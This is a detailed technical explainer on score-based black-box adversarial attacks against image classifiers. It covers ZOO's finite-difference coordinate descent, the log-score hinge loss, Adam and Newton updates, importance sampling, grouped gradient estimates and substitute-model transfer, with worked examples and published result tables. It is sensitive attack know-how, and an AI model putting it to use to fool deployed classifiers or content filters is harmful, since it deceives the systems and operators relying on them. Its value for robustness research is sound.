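# Finite-difference black-box attacks on image classifiers and the reduction of their search space

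## Attacking a classifier through its scores

The image classifiers discussed here are neural networks that take a picture and return a probability for every label on a fixed list. These probabilities, or scores, add up to 1. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute such an alteration directly. In a finite-difference attack, the attacker doesn't need the weights, but instead submits slightly different versions of an image and uses the differences in their scores to work out how to alter it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) carried out such an attack on a large network in *ZOO*, short for zeroth order optimization, which means optimising a function using only its values. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) aimed to make the attack work with fewer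 queries in *AutoZOOM*.

The classifier is a function $F:[0,1]^d \to [0,1]^K$. The input $x$ lists the brightness of each colour channel at each pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The output lists $K$ scores, where $F_k(x)$ is the score for class $k$, and the label is the class with the highest score. ZOO and AutoZOOM both used Inception-v3, a mid-2010s network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, as their large target. It has $d$ = 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 input values and $K$ = 1,000 classes. An untargeted attack succeeds when the label changes to any other class. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce a label the attacker chose beforehand.

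Two measures of distortion recur. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. Turning one value from fully off to fully on makes both norms equal 1. Shifting every value of an Inception-v3 image by one brightness level out of 255, which no one would notice, gives an L∞ norm of only 0.004 but an L2 norm of about 2.03. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made Inception-v3 misclassify images with changes this small, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. They also warned that no such norm measures human perception perfectly. ZOO and AutoZOOM both use L2.

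Carlini and Wagner assumed white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the architecture and all the weights. ZOO assumes score-only access, meaning that the attacker can submit any image and read its $K$ scores. Each such evaluation is one query. This access is still generous in one respect, because the attacker sees the scores of all the classes, including those near zero. A service that displayed only its top five labels would give him no score for most target classes.

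### The problem ZOO took over

ZOO solves Carlini and Wagner's optimisation problem with a different loss and a different source of gradients. Let $x_0$ be the original image and $t$ the target class:

$$\min_{x\in[0,1]^d}\; \|x-x_0\|_2^2 + c\, f(x,t)$$

The first term is the squared distortion. The second is the attack loss $f$, which falls as the attack nears success, multiplied by a constant $c>0$ that sets its weight relative to the distortion. If $c$ is too small, the sum is lowest when the image is left unchanged. If it is too large, the search moves quickly towards the target label but distorts the image more. On MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that their attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but produced worse images. They searched for the smallest $c$ that works by bisection.

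Bisecting to find $c$ takes many queries, because each trial value requires a whole attack. Chen and colleagues kept the bisection for small images, with up to nine rounds, but fixed $c=10$ on Inception-v3. Tu and colleagues adjusted $c$ within a single run. On ImageNet, they multiplied it by ten after every 1,000 iterations without a success, and halved it every 1,000 iterations once an attack had succeeded.

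The constraint $x\in[0,1]^d$ keeps the result a valid image. Carlini and Wagner enforced it by writing each input value as $(1+\tanh w)/2$ and optimising $w$, which can be any real number. This suits a white-box attack, but it can cause problems with finite differences. The tanh curve is almost flat when a pixel is near 0 or 1, so a small change in $w$ hardly changes the pixel, and limited numerical precision can hide the difference in the loss. Chen and colleagues had this problem on MNIST and went back to clipping the values after each update. The tanh version converged faster on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs whose pixel values are mostly away from 0 and 1.

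For the attack loss itself, Carlini and Wagner used the logits $Z$, the numbers a network computes just before a final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities: $F_k = e^{Z_k}/\sum_j e^{Z_j}$. An attacker with score-only access never sees $Z$. ZOO's targeted loss uses the logarithms of the scores:

$$f(x,t)=\max\Big\{\max_{i\neq t}\log F_i(x)-\log F_t(x),\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

The inner maximum finds the highest-scoring class other than the target. The difference is positive while that class scores above the target, zero at a tie and negative once the target is ahead. The outer maximum, the hinge, stops the loss from falling below $-\kappa$, so the attacker gains nothing by increasing the target's lead beyond that point. With $\kappa=0$, ZOO's usual setting, the loss becomes flat as soon as the target ties with the other class. Only the distortion term then has a slope, so the optimiser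 can use the remaining queries to shrink the perturbation. With a positive $\kappa$, the loss keeps falling until the target's probability is $e^{\kappa}$ times that of the next class, a margin that helps when the image must also fool another network.

For an untargeted attack, write $t_0$ for the original label:

$$f(x)=\max\Big\{\log F_{t_0}(x)-\max_{i\neq t_0}\log F_i(x),\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

Any rival will do here, and the leading rival may change along the way.

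### Why logarithms

One of ZOO's test images shows a bagel. Inception-v3 gave "bagel" 97.0%, "guillotine" 1.15% and "pretzel" 0.07%. Chen and colleagues wanted "grand piano", which started at 0.0006%, and they had picked a hard case on purpose. In natural logarithms the gap is

$$\ln 0.97 - \ln 0.000006 \approx 12.0$$

Suppose a perturbation doubles the piano's score, to 0.0012%, and leaves the bagel's unchanged. The log gap falls by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, nearly 6% of the way to a tie. A loss built on the raw scores would barely change, falling from 0.969994 to 0.969988.

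The raw gap also steers the search towards the wrong class. Differentiate the softmax at these scores and it turns out that a small rise in the guillotine logit lowers the raw gap between bagel and piano over 900 times as much as the same rise in the piano logit, because it takes probability away from "bagel". An attacker who followed that slope would be making a guillotine. The log gap has no such defect, since the softmax denominator is the same for every class and cancels:

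$$\log F_i(x)-\log F_t(x)=Z_i(x)-Z_t(x)$$

ZOO's loss recovers Carlini and Wagner's logit loss exactly from the probabilities, provided the service reports them with enough digits. AutoZOOM's formulation allows any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, but Tu and colleagues used the logarithm in their experiments, as ZOO does.

Carlini and Wagner had already measured how much the choice between logits and probabilities matters. Across 1,000 random MNIST cases with randomly chosen targets, their hinge on logits succeeded every time. The same hinge on raw probabilities succeeded in 44% to 74% of cases, depending on how they kept the pixels in range, and in 18% to 53% for the hardest targets. These were white-box attacks with exact gradients, so poor gradient estimates can't explain the failures.

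The bagel attack succeeded narrowly. "Bagel" fell to about 0.6% and "grand piano" rose to just over 0.6%, which was enough to rank first. A hinge with $\kappa=0$ requires no larger margin. An even split over 1,000 classes would give each 0.1%, so the final scores were spread over many labels. With $c=10$, the objective fell from about 120, all of it attack loss, to 11.7, all of it squared distortion (an L2 norm of 3.4).

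### What a gradient costs

To lower the objective, the attacker needs its gradient, the list of $d$ slopes that measure how fast the objective changes as each input value changes alone. Locally, the objective falls fastest in the direction opposite the gradient. Backpropagation computes all $d$ slopes at once by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers, from the loss to the pixels. This takes about as much computation as a few ordinary evaluations of the network. But backpropagation requires the weights and the intermediate values of every layer, and a score-only interface provides neither.

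The slopes of the distortion term cost nothing, since the attacker knows both images. For the attack loss he can fall back on the definition of a slope. The central difference for input value $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{f(x+h e_i)-f(x-h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $e_i$ changes value $i$ and nothing else, and $h$ is a small number, the difference interval. That takes two queries per input value. For one full gradient on Inception-v3 it comes to

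$$2 \times 268{,}203 = 536{,}406 \text{ queries.}$$

Forward differences need about half as many queries as central differences because they compare each altered image with the current one, whose loss the attacker needs only once. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) puts the number at 268,204 per gradient, which is still too many to make the method practical. Chen and colleagues estimated that each evaluation takes tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. At 20 milliseconds per image, processed one at a time, a single central-difference gradient takes about three hours, and a hundred steps of gradient descent would require 53.6 million queries. Sending images in batches saves time but doesn't reduce the number of queries, which is what a paid service charges for.

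### Borrowing a gradient from another network

Earlier attackers avoided the many queries that finite differences require by taking the gradient from a network of their own. This relies on transferability: an image that fools one network often fools another trained for the same task. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) needed only the target's labels. They collected a few images, queried the target for labels, and trained a local substitute. In each later round, they doubled the training set by adding a copy of each image, moved a little in the direction to which the substitute's output was most sensitive. They then queried for the new labels and retrained. Starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, six doublings gave 6,400 images. A digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 78.72% of the images produced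 by white-box attacks on that substitute, and 84.24% when the substitute started from 150 MNIST test digits instead. The doubling makes the number of queries grow exponentially with the number of rounds. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a variant that makes this growth linear in later rounds by expanding only a fixed number of randomly chosen images each time.

Chen and colleagues objected that attacks become less effective when transferred from a substitute model to the target, and their comparison supports this. On MNIST, the better of two substitute attacks succeeded in 40.6% of untargeted and 26.7% of targeted attempts. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 76.1% and 11.5%. ZOO succeeded in 100% of untargeted attempts on both datasets and in 97% to 99% of targeted ones.

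The comparison was uneven, though. The substitute was trained on the classifier's labels, while ZOO used its scores. The substitute's training set, 150 images doubled five times, would take 4,800 queries, shared among all the images attacked afterwards, whereas ZOO's settings on MNIST allowed up to 768,000 queries for each image and each trial value of $c$. The comparison does show that direct estimation can come close to white-box results when the number of queries is not a constraint.

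Chen and colleagues did not run a substitute attack on Inception-v3. They argued that it would require a substitute of similar capacity and a tremendous amount of data augmentation to train it. That is plausible for a substitute trained by querying, but an attacker can also download a trained network. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu et al., 2016) did this with five ImageNet models. Untargeted examples made on one model transferred well to the others, which classified only 5% to 39% of them correctly. Targeted examples made on one model almost never received their target label from the others. A large share did only when the examples were made by attacking several models at once.

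The transferable images were also heavily distorted, deviating from the originals by about 23 brightness levels out of 255 (root mean square). Images with deviations below 2 did not transfer well, whereas the bagel image produced by ZOO deviates by about 1.7. Using the gradient of one other network was therefore a poor option in 2017 for producing a chosen label with a small perturbation, which is what ZOO was designed to do.

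### Two ways to pay less

The attacker can use fewer than 536,406 queries per update by measuring fewer directions and moving on a partial or rough gradient. ZOO estimates the slopes for 128 input values and updates those, while AutoZOOM starts with a single random direction that changes every value at once. Ilyas and colleagues tested how rough the gradient can be with an attack that takes one step, moving every input value up or down by 0.05 (13 brightness levels) according to the sign of its slope. They set a random 20% of the signs correctly and the rest by coin toss, so about 60% were right, and the step still caused misclassification on more than 60% of ImageNet images. The attack was untargeted and its step was fairly large, so the result is weaker evidence that a rough gradient would work in a case like the bagel.

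The attacker can also reduce the number of queries by searching fewer variables. For example, the attacker might optimise a grid of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers and enlarge it to a full-size perturbation before each query. A complete central-difference gradient then takes 6,144 queries, about 87 times fewer than at full size, but the attack can only find perturbations that the enlargement can produce.

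## Estimating the gradient one pixel at a time

ZOO works on one input value, or coordinate, at a time. The red, green and blue values of a pixel count as three coordinates. The attacker picks a coordinate $i$ at random, queries the model at $x+he_i$ and $x-he_i$ to get the central difference, moves the value in the direction that lowers the objective, and then picks another coordinate. Chen and colleagues set $h=0.0001$ in all their experiments. That is about a fortieth of one brightness level, so the attack needs an interface that accepts unrounded pixel values.

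### How accurate the slope is

Expand the loss around the current image with a Taylor series, writing $f'$, $f''$ and $f'''$ for its derivatives along coordinate $i$:

$$f(x+he_i)=f+hf'+\tfrac{h^2}{2}f''+\tfrac{h^3}{6}f'''+\dots$$

$$f(x-he_i)=f-hf'+\tfrac{h^2}{2}f''-\tfrac{h^3}{6}f'''+\dots$$

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels both $f$ and the $f''$ term. Dividing by $2h$ leaves

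$$\frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h}=f'+\tfrac{h^2}{6}f'''+\dots$$

The error is therefore $O(h^2)$, so halving $h$ reduces it to a quarter. In a forward difference, the $f''$ term does not cancel, so the error is about $\tfrac{h}{2}f''$. If $f''=10$ and $f'''=100$, then at $h=0.0001$ the forward difference is off by 0.0005 and the central difference by 0.00000017.

The expansion assumes a smooth loss, but these losses have kinks. The small networks that Chen and colleagues attacked consist of convolutions, max pooling and ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The networks' logits are therefore piecewise linear in the pixels, and so is ZOO's loss, which is a difference of two logits. The central difference is exact for any $h$ as long as both queries stay on the same linear piece. If there is a kink between them, the result is an average of the slopes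 on either side. Floating-point rounding adds a separate error that grows as $h$ shrinks.

Here is one step with made-up numbers. A pixel in a greyscale image is at 0.50, its original value, and $c=1$. The attack loss is 4.00000, so the leading class scores about 55 times as high as the target. The two queries give 4.00012 and 3.99988:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{4.00012-3.99988}{0.0002}=1.2$$

The distortion term has slope $2(x_i-x_{0,i})$, which is zero here because the pixel hasn't changed yet. The total slope is positive, so the attacker darkens the pixel. Lowering its value by 0.01 should reduce the attack loss by 0.012, and it adds 0.0001 to the squared distortion. Closing the gap at that rate would take more than 300 steps.

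### Why not measure the whole gradient first

Coordinate descent still takes two queries to estimate each slope. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so 6,144 queries are enough for either one step along the full gradient or 24 updates of 128 values each. If the slopes never changed, 24 batches that covered every value once would lead to the same image as the full step. But slopes change as the image changes, and the attacker measures each batch's slopes on an image that already includes the earlier updates.

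A function of two variables shows how updating one coordinate at a time can save queries. Take $f=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2$ and let $s=x_1+x_2$. The slope in each variable is $s$. Lowering $x_1$ alone by $s$ brings the sum to zero, which minimizes $f$. Lowering both variables by $s$ brings the sum to $-s$, which leaves $f$ unchanged. Full gradient descent has to take smaller steps to avoid this, and when many variables act alike, the step size must be inversely proportional to their number. On Inception-v3, each of those small steps would require 536,406 queries.

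In practice Chen and colleagues measured 128 coordinates per iteration and updated them together, which takes 256 queries. They worked in batches to use the graphics processor efficiently. All 128 slopes come from the same image, so a batch can still overshoot in the way just described, though much less than a full gradient step on a large image. They drew the coordinates uniformly on small images, but on large ones they favoured regions where the attack had already changed the image most.

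### Adam, with a counter for each coordinate

The slope gives the direction of the move, and an update rule sets its size. Chen and colleagues tried plain gradient descent and several variants, and found that Adam, an optimiser widely used to train neural networks, did significantly better. Carlini and Wagner, who had also used Adam for their white-box attack, found that it reached solutions of the same quality as standard gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, but substantially faster.

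Adam keeps two running averages for each coordinate, one of the slope and one of its square:

$$M_i\leftarrow 0.9\,M_i+0.1\,\hat g_i,\qquad v_i\leftarrow 0.999\,v_i+0.001\,\hat g_i^2$$

Both start at zero, so at first they are too small. Adam corrects for this with the number of updates so far, $T_i$, and then moves the coordinate by

$$\delta=-\eta\,\frac{M_i/(1-0.9^{T_i})}{\sqrt{v_i/(1-0.999^{T_i})}}$$

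where $\eta$ is the step size, 0.01 on the small images. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) On the first update the corrected averages are just $\hat g_i$ and $\hat g_i^2$, so the coordinate moves by $\eta$ whatever the size of its slope. The pixel in the example goes from 0.50 to 0.49. Suppose that on its next turn the total slope has dropped to 0.58. Adam then moves it by 0.0093, because the earlier, steeper slope still counts in both averages.

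Ordinary training updates every variable at every step, so Adam can use one step counter for all of them. In ZOO, a coordinate may not get its first update for hundreds of iterations, so each coordinate needs its own counter. If a shared counter stood at 1,000 when a coordinate was first updated, Adam's bias corrections would be close to those for a coordinate with a long history, and the first update would be about 2.5 times too large.

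### Newton's method

Chen and colleagues also tried a rule that takes account of how fast the slope itself changes. Adding the two Taylor expansions, instead of subtracting them, cancels the slope and leaves the curvature:

$$\hat H_i=\frac{f(x+he_i)-2f(x)+f(x-he_i)}{h^2}$$

The error is again $O(h^2)$ for a smooth loss. The slope estimate already uses the outer two values. The middle value, $f(x)$, is the same for every coordinate in the batch, so estimating 128 curvatures takes only one extra query in total. An attacker would often make that query anyway to check whether the attack has already succeeded.

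Newton's method treats the objective along the coordinate as a parabola whose lowest point lies $-\hat g_i/\hat H_i$ away. ZOO-Newton moves a fraction $\eta$ of that distance:

$$\delta=-\eta\,\hat g_i/\hat H_i\quad\text{if }\hat H_i>0,\qquad \delta=-\eta\,\hat g_i\quad\text{if }\hat H_i\le 0$$

The second case handles negative curvature, where the parabola opens downwards and the formula would lead uphill to its top, and zero curvature, where the formula would divide by zero. In both situations the attacker takes an ordinary gradient step. The published rule has no such safeguard for curvature that is positive but tiny. An estimate of 0.001 would turn a slope of 1.2 into a move of 12, although pixel values range only from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

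The curvature estimate is probably of little use to the attacker for these small networks. In the example, the loss at the current image lies exactly halfway between the two queried values, so the attack loss has no curvature. The squared distortion contributes a constant 2, and Newton's rule moves the pixel by $0.01\times1.2/2=0.006$. If the attacker optimises the pixels directly, the rule reduces to gradient descent with a step size of 0.005 on any straight piece of the loss. If the current image lies on a kink where the slope jumps by 0.1, the formula gives a curvature of $0.1/h=1{,}000$, and the pixel barely moves. The formula also divides rounding errors by $h^2$, which makes the curvature estimate far less reliable than the slope estimate.

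### Keeping pixels in range

With the substitution $x_i=(1+\tanh w_i)/2$, a small change in $w_i$ changes the pixel by $2x_i(1-x_i)$ times as much. This factor is 0.5 at mid-grey but 0.0002 for a nearly black pixel at 0.0001, where moving $w_i$ by $h$ moves the pixel by only $2\times10^{-8}$. With a slope of 1.2, the two queried losses differ by about $5\times10^{-8}$. The gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 4 is about five times this difference, so the difference will usually round to zero. Most of an MNIST image is black background, which is why the estimates vanished there.

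Clipping, the fallback on MNIST, also has drawbacks. Carlini and Wagner warned that it can upset optimisers with momentum, because it changes the image in a way that the running averages don't reflect. It did no harm in their own MNIST tests. With the logit hinge and randomly chosen targets, clipping after each step gave a mean L2 distortion of 3.41, against 3.47 with tanh, and both always succeeded. *ZO-AdaMM*, a paper from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab on a later gradient-free relative of Adam, proves that adaptive methods can fail to converge when they return to the permitted region by moving to the nearest point in Euclidean distance. This is less of a concern here because pixel limits apply to each coordinate separately, so clipping gives the nearest valid image even if one measures distance with Adam's own scaling.

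When a pixel is exactly 0, the lower of the two queries sets its brightness to −0.0001, which is below the valid range. A network running on the attacker's own machine accepts this value, but a service that silently clips its inputs would return the score of the unchanged image. The estimated slope would then be half the true slope wherever the loss is linear.

### Searching for the constant

Chen and colleagues started the search for $c$ at 0.01 and ended a trial early if the loss hadn't fallen for 100 iterations. A later open-source version, Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.zeroth_order_optimization*, multiplies $c$ by ten after each failure until an attack succeeds. After that, it tries the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that worked. Under this rule, if 0.01 and 0.1 fail and 1 succeeds, the remaining six of ZOO's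 nine trials reduce the interval's width from 0.9 to about 0.014.

The default settings in that code give a rather different attack from ZOO as Chen and colleagues ran it, though, so a failure under them is very weak evidence about the original. The difference interval is 0.2, a fifth of the brightness range if pixels run from 0 to 1, and by the Taylor formula the leading error term is four million times larger than at 0.0001. The loss uses raw probabilities without the logarithm. Each trial value of $c$ gets at most 20 iterations with one coordinate each, so at most 20 pixels of an image can change.

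### Resetting Adam after the first success

After the attack first succeeds, only the distortion term has a nonzero gradient, but Chen and colleagues noticed that Adam kept moving the image towards the target label. They attributed this to Adam's running averages, which become outdated when there are many coordinates and each is rarely updated. They therefore reset all the averages to zero at the first success.

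A worked example shows that the diagnosis is plausible. Take a coordinate with an average slope of 1.2 that the attack has pushed 0.1 below its original value. After success, the distortion term gives it a slope of −0.2, so the value should move back up. But each new slope gets a weight of only 0.1 in $M_i$, so the average stays positive, and Adam keeps lowering the value, until the nineteenth update. The final stage of the bagel attack had 49,152 coordinates. With uniform sampling, each would be updated about once every 384 iterations, so nineteen updates would take about 7,300 iterations. Only 4,773 were left after the first success. The average of the squared slopes decays even more slowly, and would keep the corrective moves at about a sixth of their proper size even after the direction had reversed.

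On the bagel image, the reset lowered the final L2 norm only from 3.48 to 3.43, or 1.6%. It could not affect when the attack first succeeded, since the two runs differ only after that point. The difference, which Chen and colleagues called noticeable, comes from a single image. The stale averages may matter less in practice than the arithmetic suggests, partly because importance sampling updates the most-changed coordinates more often than once in 384 iterations.

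### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues attacked the two small networks from Carlini and Wagner's study. One correctly classified 99.5% of MNIST test images, and the other 80% of CIFAR-10 test images. The CIFAR-10 network was weak for its time, when the best models reached 95%, and neither network had any defence against attacks. Chen and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 200 random test images from each set. For the targeted attacks, they took 100 images and tried all nine wrong labels for each, making 900 attacks. They skipped images that the network already misclassified.

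Chen and colleagues gave the white-box attack and ZOO the same step size and the same search over $c$. For each trial value of $c$, the white-box attack ran for 1,000 iterations, and ZOO ran for 3,000 on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. They attacked the substitute model with both the Carlini-Wagner attack and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel once by a fixed amount, here 0.4, in the direction given by the sign of its slope. The table gives their reported success rates, average L2 distortion and average minutes per attack. The times for the substitute attacks exclude training the substitute model, which took 6.16 minutes on MNIST and 7.81 on CIFAR-10.

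| Attack | Untargeted: success | L2 | Minutes | Targeted: success | L2 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | | | | |
| White-box Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 1.48 | 0.48 | 100% | 2.01 | 0.53 |
| ZOO-Adam | 100% | 1.50 | 1.38 | 98.9% | 1.99 | 1.62 |
| ZOO-Newton | 100% | 1.52 | 2.75 | 98.9% | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Substitute, FGSM | 40.6% | – | under 0.01 | 7.5% | – | under 0.01 |
| Substitute, Carlini-Wagner | 33.3% | 3.61 | 0.76 | 26.7% | 5.27 | 0.80 |
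| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
| White-box Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.180 | 0.20 | 100% | 0.380 | 0.16 |
| ZOO-Adam | 100% | 0.200 | 3.43 | 96.8% | 0.399 | 3.95 |
| ZOO-Newton | 100% | 0.236 | 4.41 | 97.0% | 0.542 | 4.40 |
| Substitute, FGSM | 76.1% | – | under 0.01 | 11.5% | – | under 0.01 |
| Substitute, Carlini-Wagner | 25.3% | 2.97 | 0.47 | 5.3% | 5.74 | 0.49 |

On MNIST, ZOO-Adam matched the white-box attack almost exactly. Its average distortion on targeted attacks was slightly lower, but that probably means little, since it failed on about ten of the 900 and those were presumably hard cases. On CIFAR-10 it needed 11% more distortion for untargeted attacks and 5% more for targeted ones, likely because it updated each value fewer times. A full run of 3,000 iterations on MNIST updates each of the 784 pixels about 490 times, while a run of 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 updates each of the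 3,072 values only about 42 times. The white-box attack updates every value in every iteration, so a gap of 5% to 11% is rather small.

The reported times understate how long such an attack would take against a remote service. Chen and colleagues ran the networks in batches on their own graphics processor, and they reported running times in minutes rather than the number of queries. Nine full trials would take 6.9 million queries on MNIST and 2.3 million on CIFAR-10. Early stopping must have avoided some of these queries, but the published averages don't show how many.

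Adam beat Newton on time and distortion in all four comparisons. The widest gap was on targeted CIFAR-10 attacks, where Newton's images had 36% more distortion. Newton succeeded slightly more often there, by about two attacks in 900. The code page, IBM's *ZOO Attack*, recommends Adam with carefully tuned parameters but describes Newton as more stable close to the optimum. The table shows no such advantage, but it reports averages, which would not show how steadily a single run settled. Both rules used $\eta=0.01$, which suits Adam but moves Newton only 1% of the estimated distance to the minimum at each update. A larger value might have narrowed the gap.

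Curvature could still be a useful guide despite this result. ZOO-Newton treats each coordinate separately and ignores how changing one pixel alters the slope of another. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2018) used the Hessian, the full table of second derivatives, which includes those interactions, in *Hessian-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Black-Box Adversarial Attack*. They derived a faster convergence rate and a lower query count for losses whose Hessian has a suitable structure.

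The substitute attacks did far worse, even though Chen and colleagues gave the substitute exactly the same architecture as the target. A real attacker would rarely know the architecture, and they expected a mismatch to lower the success rates further. The 76.1% for FGSM on CIFAR-10 also overstates the method's performance, because moving all 3,072 values by 0.4 gives an L2 norm of up to 22, about a hundred times the distortion of ZOO's images. The substitute was faster over many images. On MNIST its untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack failed two times in three, but it took 0.76 minutes per image against ZOO-Adam's 1.38, which made up for the training time after about ten images.

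## Choosing and grouping coordinates

ZOO measures 128 coordinates per iteration, so on a large image the attacker has to choose which ones. With uniform sampling on a full-size Inception-v3 image, each coordinate would come up about once in 2,095 iterations, and measuring it would take two queries whether or not it mattered. Chen and colleagues expected pixels near the main object to matter more than pixels in the corners or at the edges, so they looked for a way to measure the pixels near the object more often.

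### Sampling where the image has already changed

Their rule, importance sampling, uses the perturbation found so far as a map of the important areas. It has four steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every change the attack has made.
2. Divide each colour channel into an 8 × 8 grid of regions and keep the largest change in each region (max pooling).
3. Enlarge the grids to the size of the attack space, so that each variable gets a value from its region.
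4. Divide all the values by their sum, which turns them into probabilities, and draw the next coordinates accordingly.

In the bagel attack, Chen and colleagues first used the rule when they moved from an attack space of 32 × 32 × 3 variables to one of 64 × 64 × 3. Each 4 × 4 square of the old perturbation became one region, which covered 8 × 8 of the new variables. If the largest change was 0.10 in one region and 0.01 in another, the attacker would pick a given variable in the first region ten times as often as one in the second. The red channel had changed most, so the attacker picked red values more often than green or blue ones.

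The rule reinforces itself because a variable that the attacker picks often gets more chances to move, and if it moves further, the attacker picks it more often. Adam strengthens this effect because its steps are roughly the same size whatever the slope. A variable's total change therefore depends less on how steep its slope was than on how often the attacker picked it and how consistently the slope kept the same sign. A region where nothing had changed would get a probability of zero, and the attacker would never measure it.

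Importance sampling needs to start from a search that covers all coordinates evenly. Chen and colleagues therefore didn't use it in the 32 × 32 × 3 space, which has only 3,072 variables. In the first 2,000 iterations of the bagel attack, each variable was updated about 83 times on average. The attack found no misclassified image in that space, but the resulting perturbation was used to set the first sampling probabilities in the larger space. They also didn't use importance sampling for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the images are small. The bagel attack still succeeded without importance sampling, but took about 2,000 more iterations.

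### One slope for a whole group

Even with good sampling, most coordinates go unmeasured in any one iteration. In 2018, Bhagoji, He and colleagues, in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, covered all of them at a lower cost by measuring them in groups. They used the estimate in a different kind of attack from ZOO. ZOO looks for the smallest perturbation that works, whereas their Gradient Estimation attacks set a limit $\epsilon$ on the L∞ norm and accept any misclassified image within it. The single-step version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with an estimated gradient $\hat g$ in place of the true one:

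$$x' = x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$$

Bhagoji and colleagues used the same attack loss as ZOO, a difference of log scores. The iterative version of their attack takes several smaller steps, estimates the gradient again before each one, and keeps the image within $\epsilon$ of the original. They took 40 steps of 0.01 with $\epsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST, and ten steps of one brightness level with an $\epsilon$ of eight levels on CIFAR-10.

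Random grouping provides the estimate. The attacker shuffles the $d$ coordinates and cuts the list into groups of $k$. For a group $S$, let $v$ be the vector with 1 at every coordinate in $S$ and 0 elsewhere. The attacker queries the model at $x+hv$ and $x-hv$, and gives every coordinate $i$ in the group the same slope:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{f(x+hv)-f(x-hv)}{2hk}$$

When $h$ is small, the difference divided by $2h$ is the slope along $v$, which equals the sum of the slopes of the coordinates in $S$. Dividing this sum by $k$ gives the mean slope. A full estimate takes $2\lceil d/k\rceil$ queries, where the brackets round up. The paper's text gives $\lceil d/k\rceil$, but the published algorithm makes two queries per group, and the totals in the results match the higher figure.

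A CIFAR-10 image has $d$ = 3,072 values. Dividing them into groups of eight gives 384 groups, which take 768 queries to measure, compared with 6,144 for measuring every value separately. Suppose the slopes in one group are 1.2, −0.4, 0.3, −0.9, 0.8, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.7. They add up to 1.6, so each value is assigned a slope of 0.2, which has the right sign for five of the eight. Lowering all eight values by $\epsilon$ reduces the loss by about $1.6\epsilon$, to a first approximation. An attacker who knew every sign could have reduced it by $4.6\epsilon$.

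How much of the gradient survives this averaging? Suppose the slopes are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The mean of $k$ slopes then has variance $\sigma^2/k$. Within a group, the estimate consists of $k$ copies of that mean, so its expected squared length is

$$k\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{k}=\sigma^2,$$

while the true slopes have an expected squared length of $k\sigma^2$. A fraction $1/k$ survives. With groups of eight on CIFAR-10, that is $384\sigma^2$ out of $3{,}072\sigma^2$.

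By this measure, grouping gains nothing over ordinary sampling. An attacker who used the same 768 queries to measure 384 randomly chosen coordinates exactly would also keep an eighth of the squared gradient on average. Grouping does help a sign attack, because the attack moves every value by the full $\epsilon$. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, the sum of a group is typically $\sqrt{k}$ times as large as a single slope, and there are $d/k$ groups. A step based on groups of eight therefore lowers the loss by $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 35%, of what exact signs would achieve, compared with 12.5% for moving only the 384 measured values.

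Real slopes are not independent. Ilyas and colleagues averaged the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images over square tiles and found that the averaged gradient still pointed in a fairly similar direction to the original, even when the tiles were large. Neighbouring pixels thus tend to have similar slopes. Random grouping makes no use of this, because it scatters neighbours across different groups. If the slopes within a group have an average correlation $\rho$, the surviving fraction is

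$$\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}.$$

If the gradient components in a group of $k=8$ pixels had zero mean, equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the group average would keep an expected 39% of their squared norm, compared with 12.5% if they were uncorrelated. An attacker who grouped adjacent pixels, whose gradients tend to be correlated, could therefore get a better estimate from the same number of queries. This is one reason to search for a low-resolution perturbation.

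### How many signs have to be right

Chen and colleagues defended ZOO's imprecise slopes by pointing out that FGSM fools networks with nothing but signs. Many of the signs can be wrong as well. If a fraction $p$ of the signs is right, and the errors are unrelated to the steepness of the slopes, one step should lower the loss on average by

$$\epsilon\,(2p-1)\sum_i|g_i|,$$

as long as the loss is nearly linear over the step. When Ilyas and colleagues set a random 20% of the signs correctly and tossed a coin for the others, $p$ was 0.6. The step should then have been as effective as one with perfect signs and a fifth of the size. Their step was 0.05, so the equivalent is 0.01, or between two and three brightness levels. A perturbation that small can fool many undefended networks when all its signs are right.

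The coin tosses do little harm because there are so many that their effects mostly cancel. On an Inception-v3 image with normally distributed slopes of standard deviation $\sigma$, the correct fifth would lower the loss by about $42{,}800\,\epsilon\sigma$. The other four fifths would raise or lower it by a random amount, typically $460\,\epsilon\sigma$, or about a hundredth as much. On an image with only a few dozen values, the random change could easily cancel the useful part of the step.

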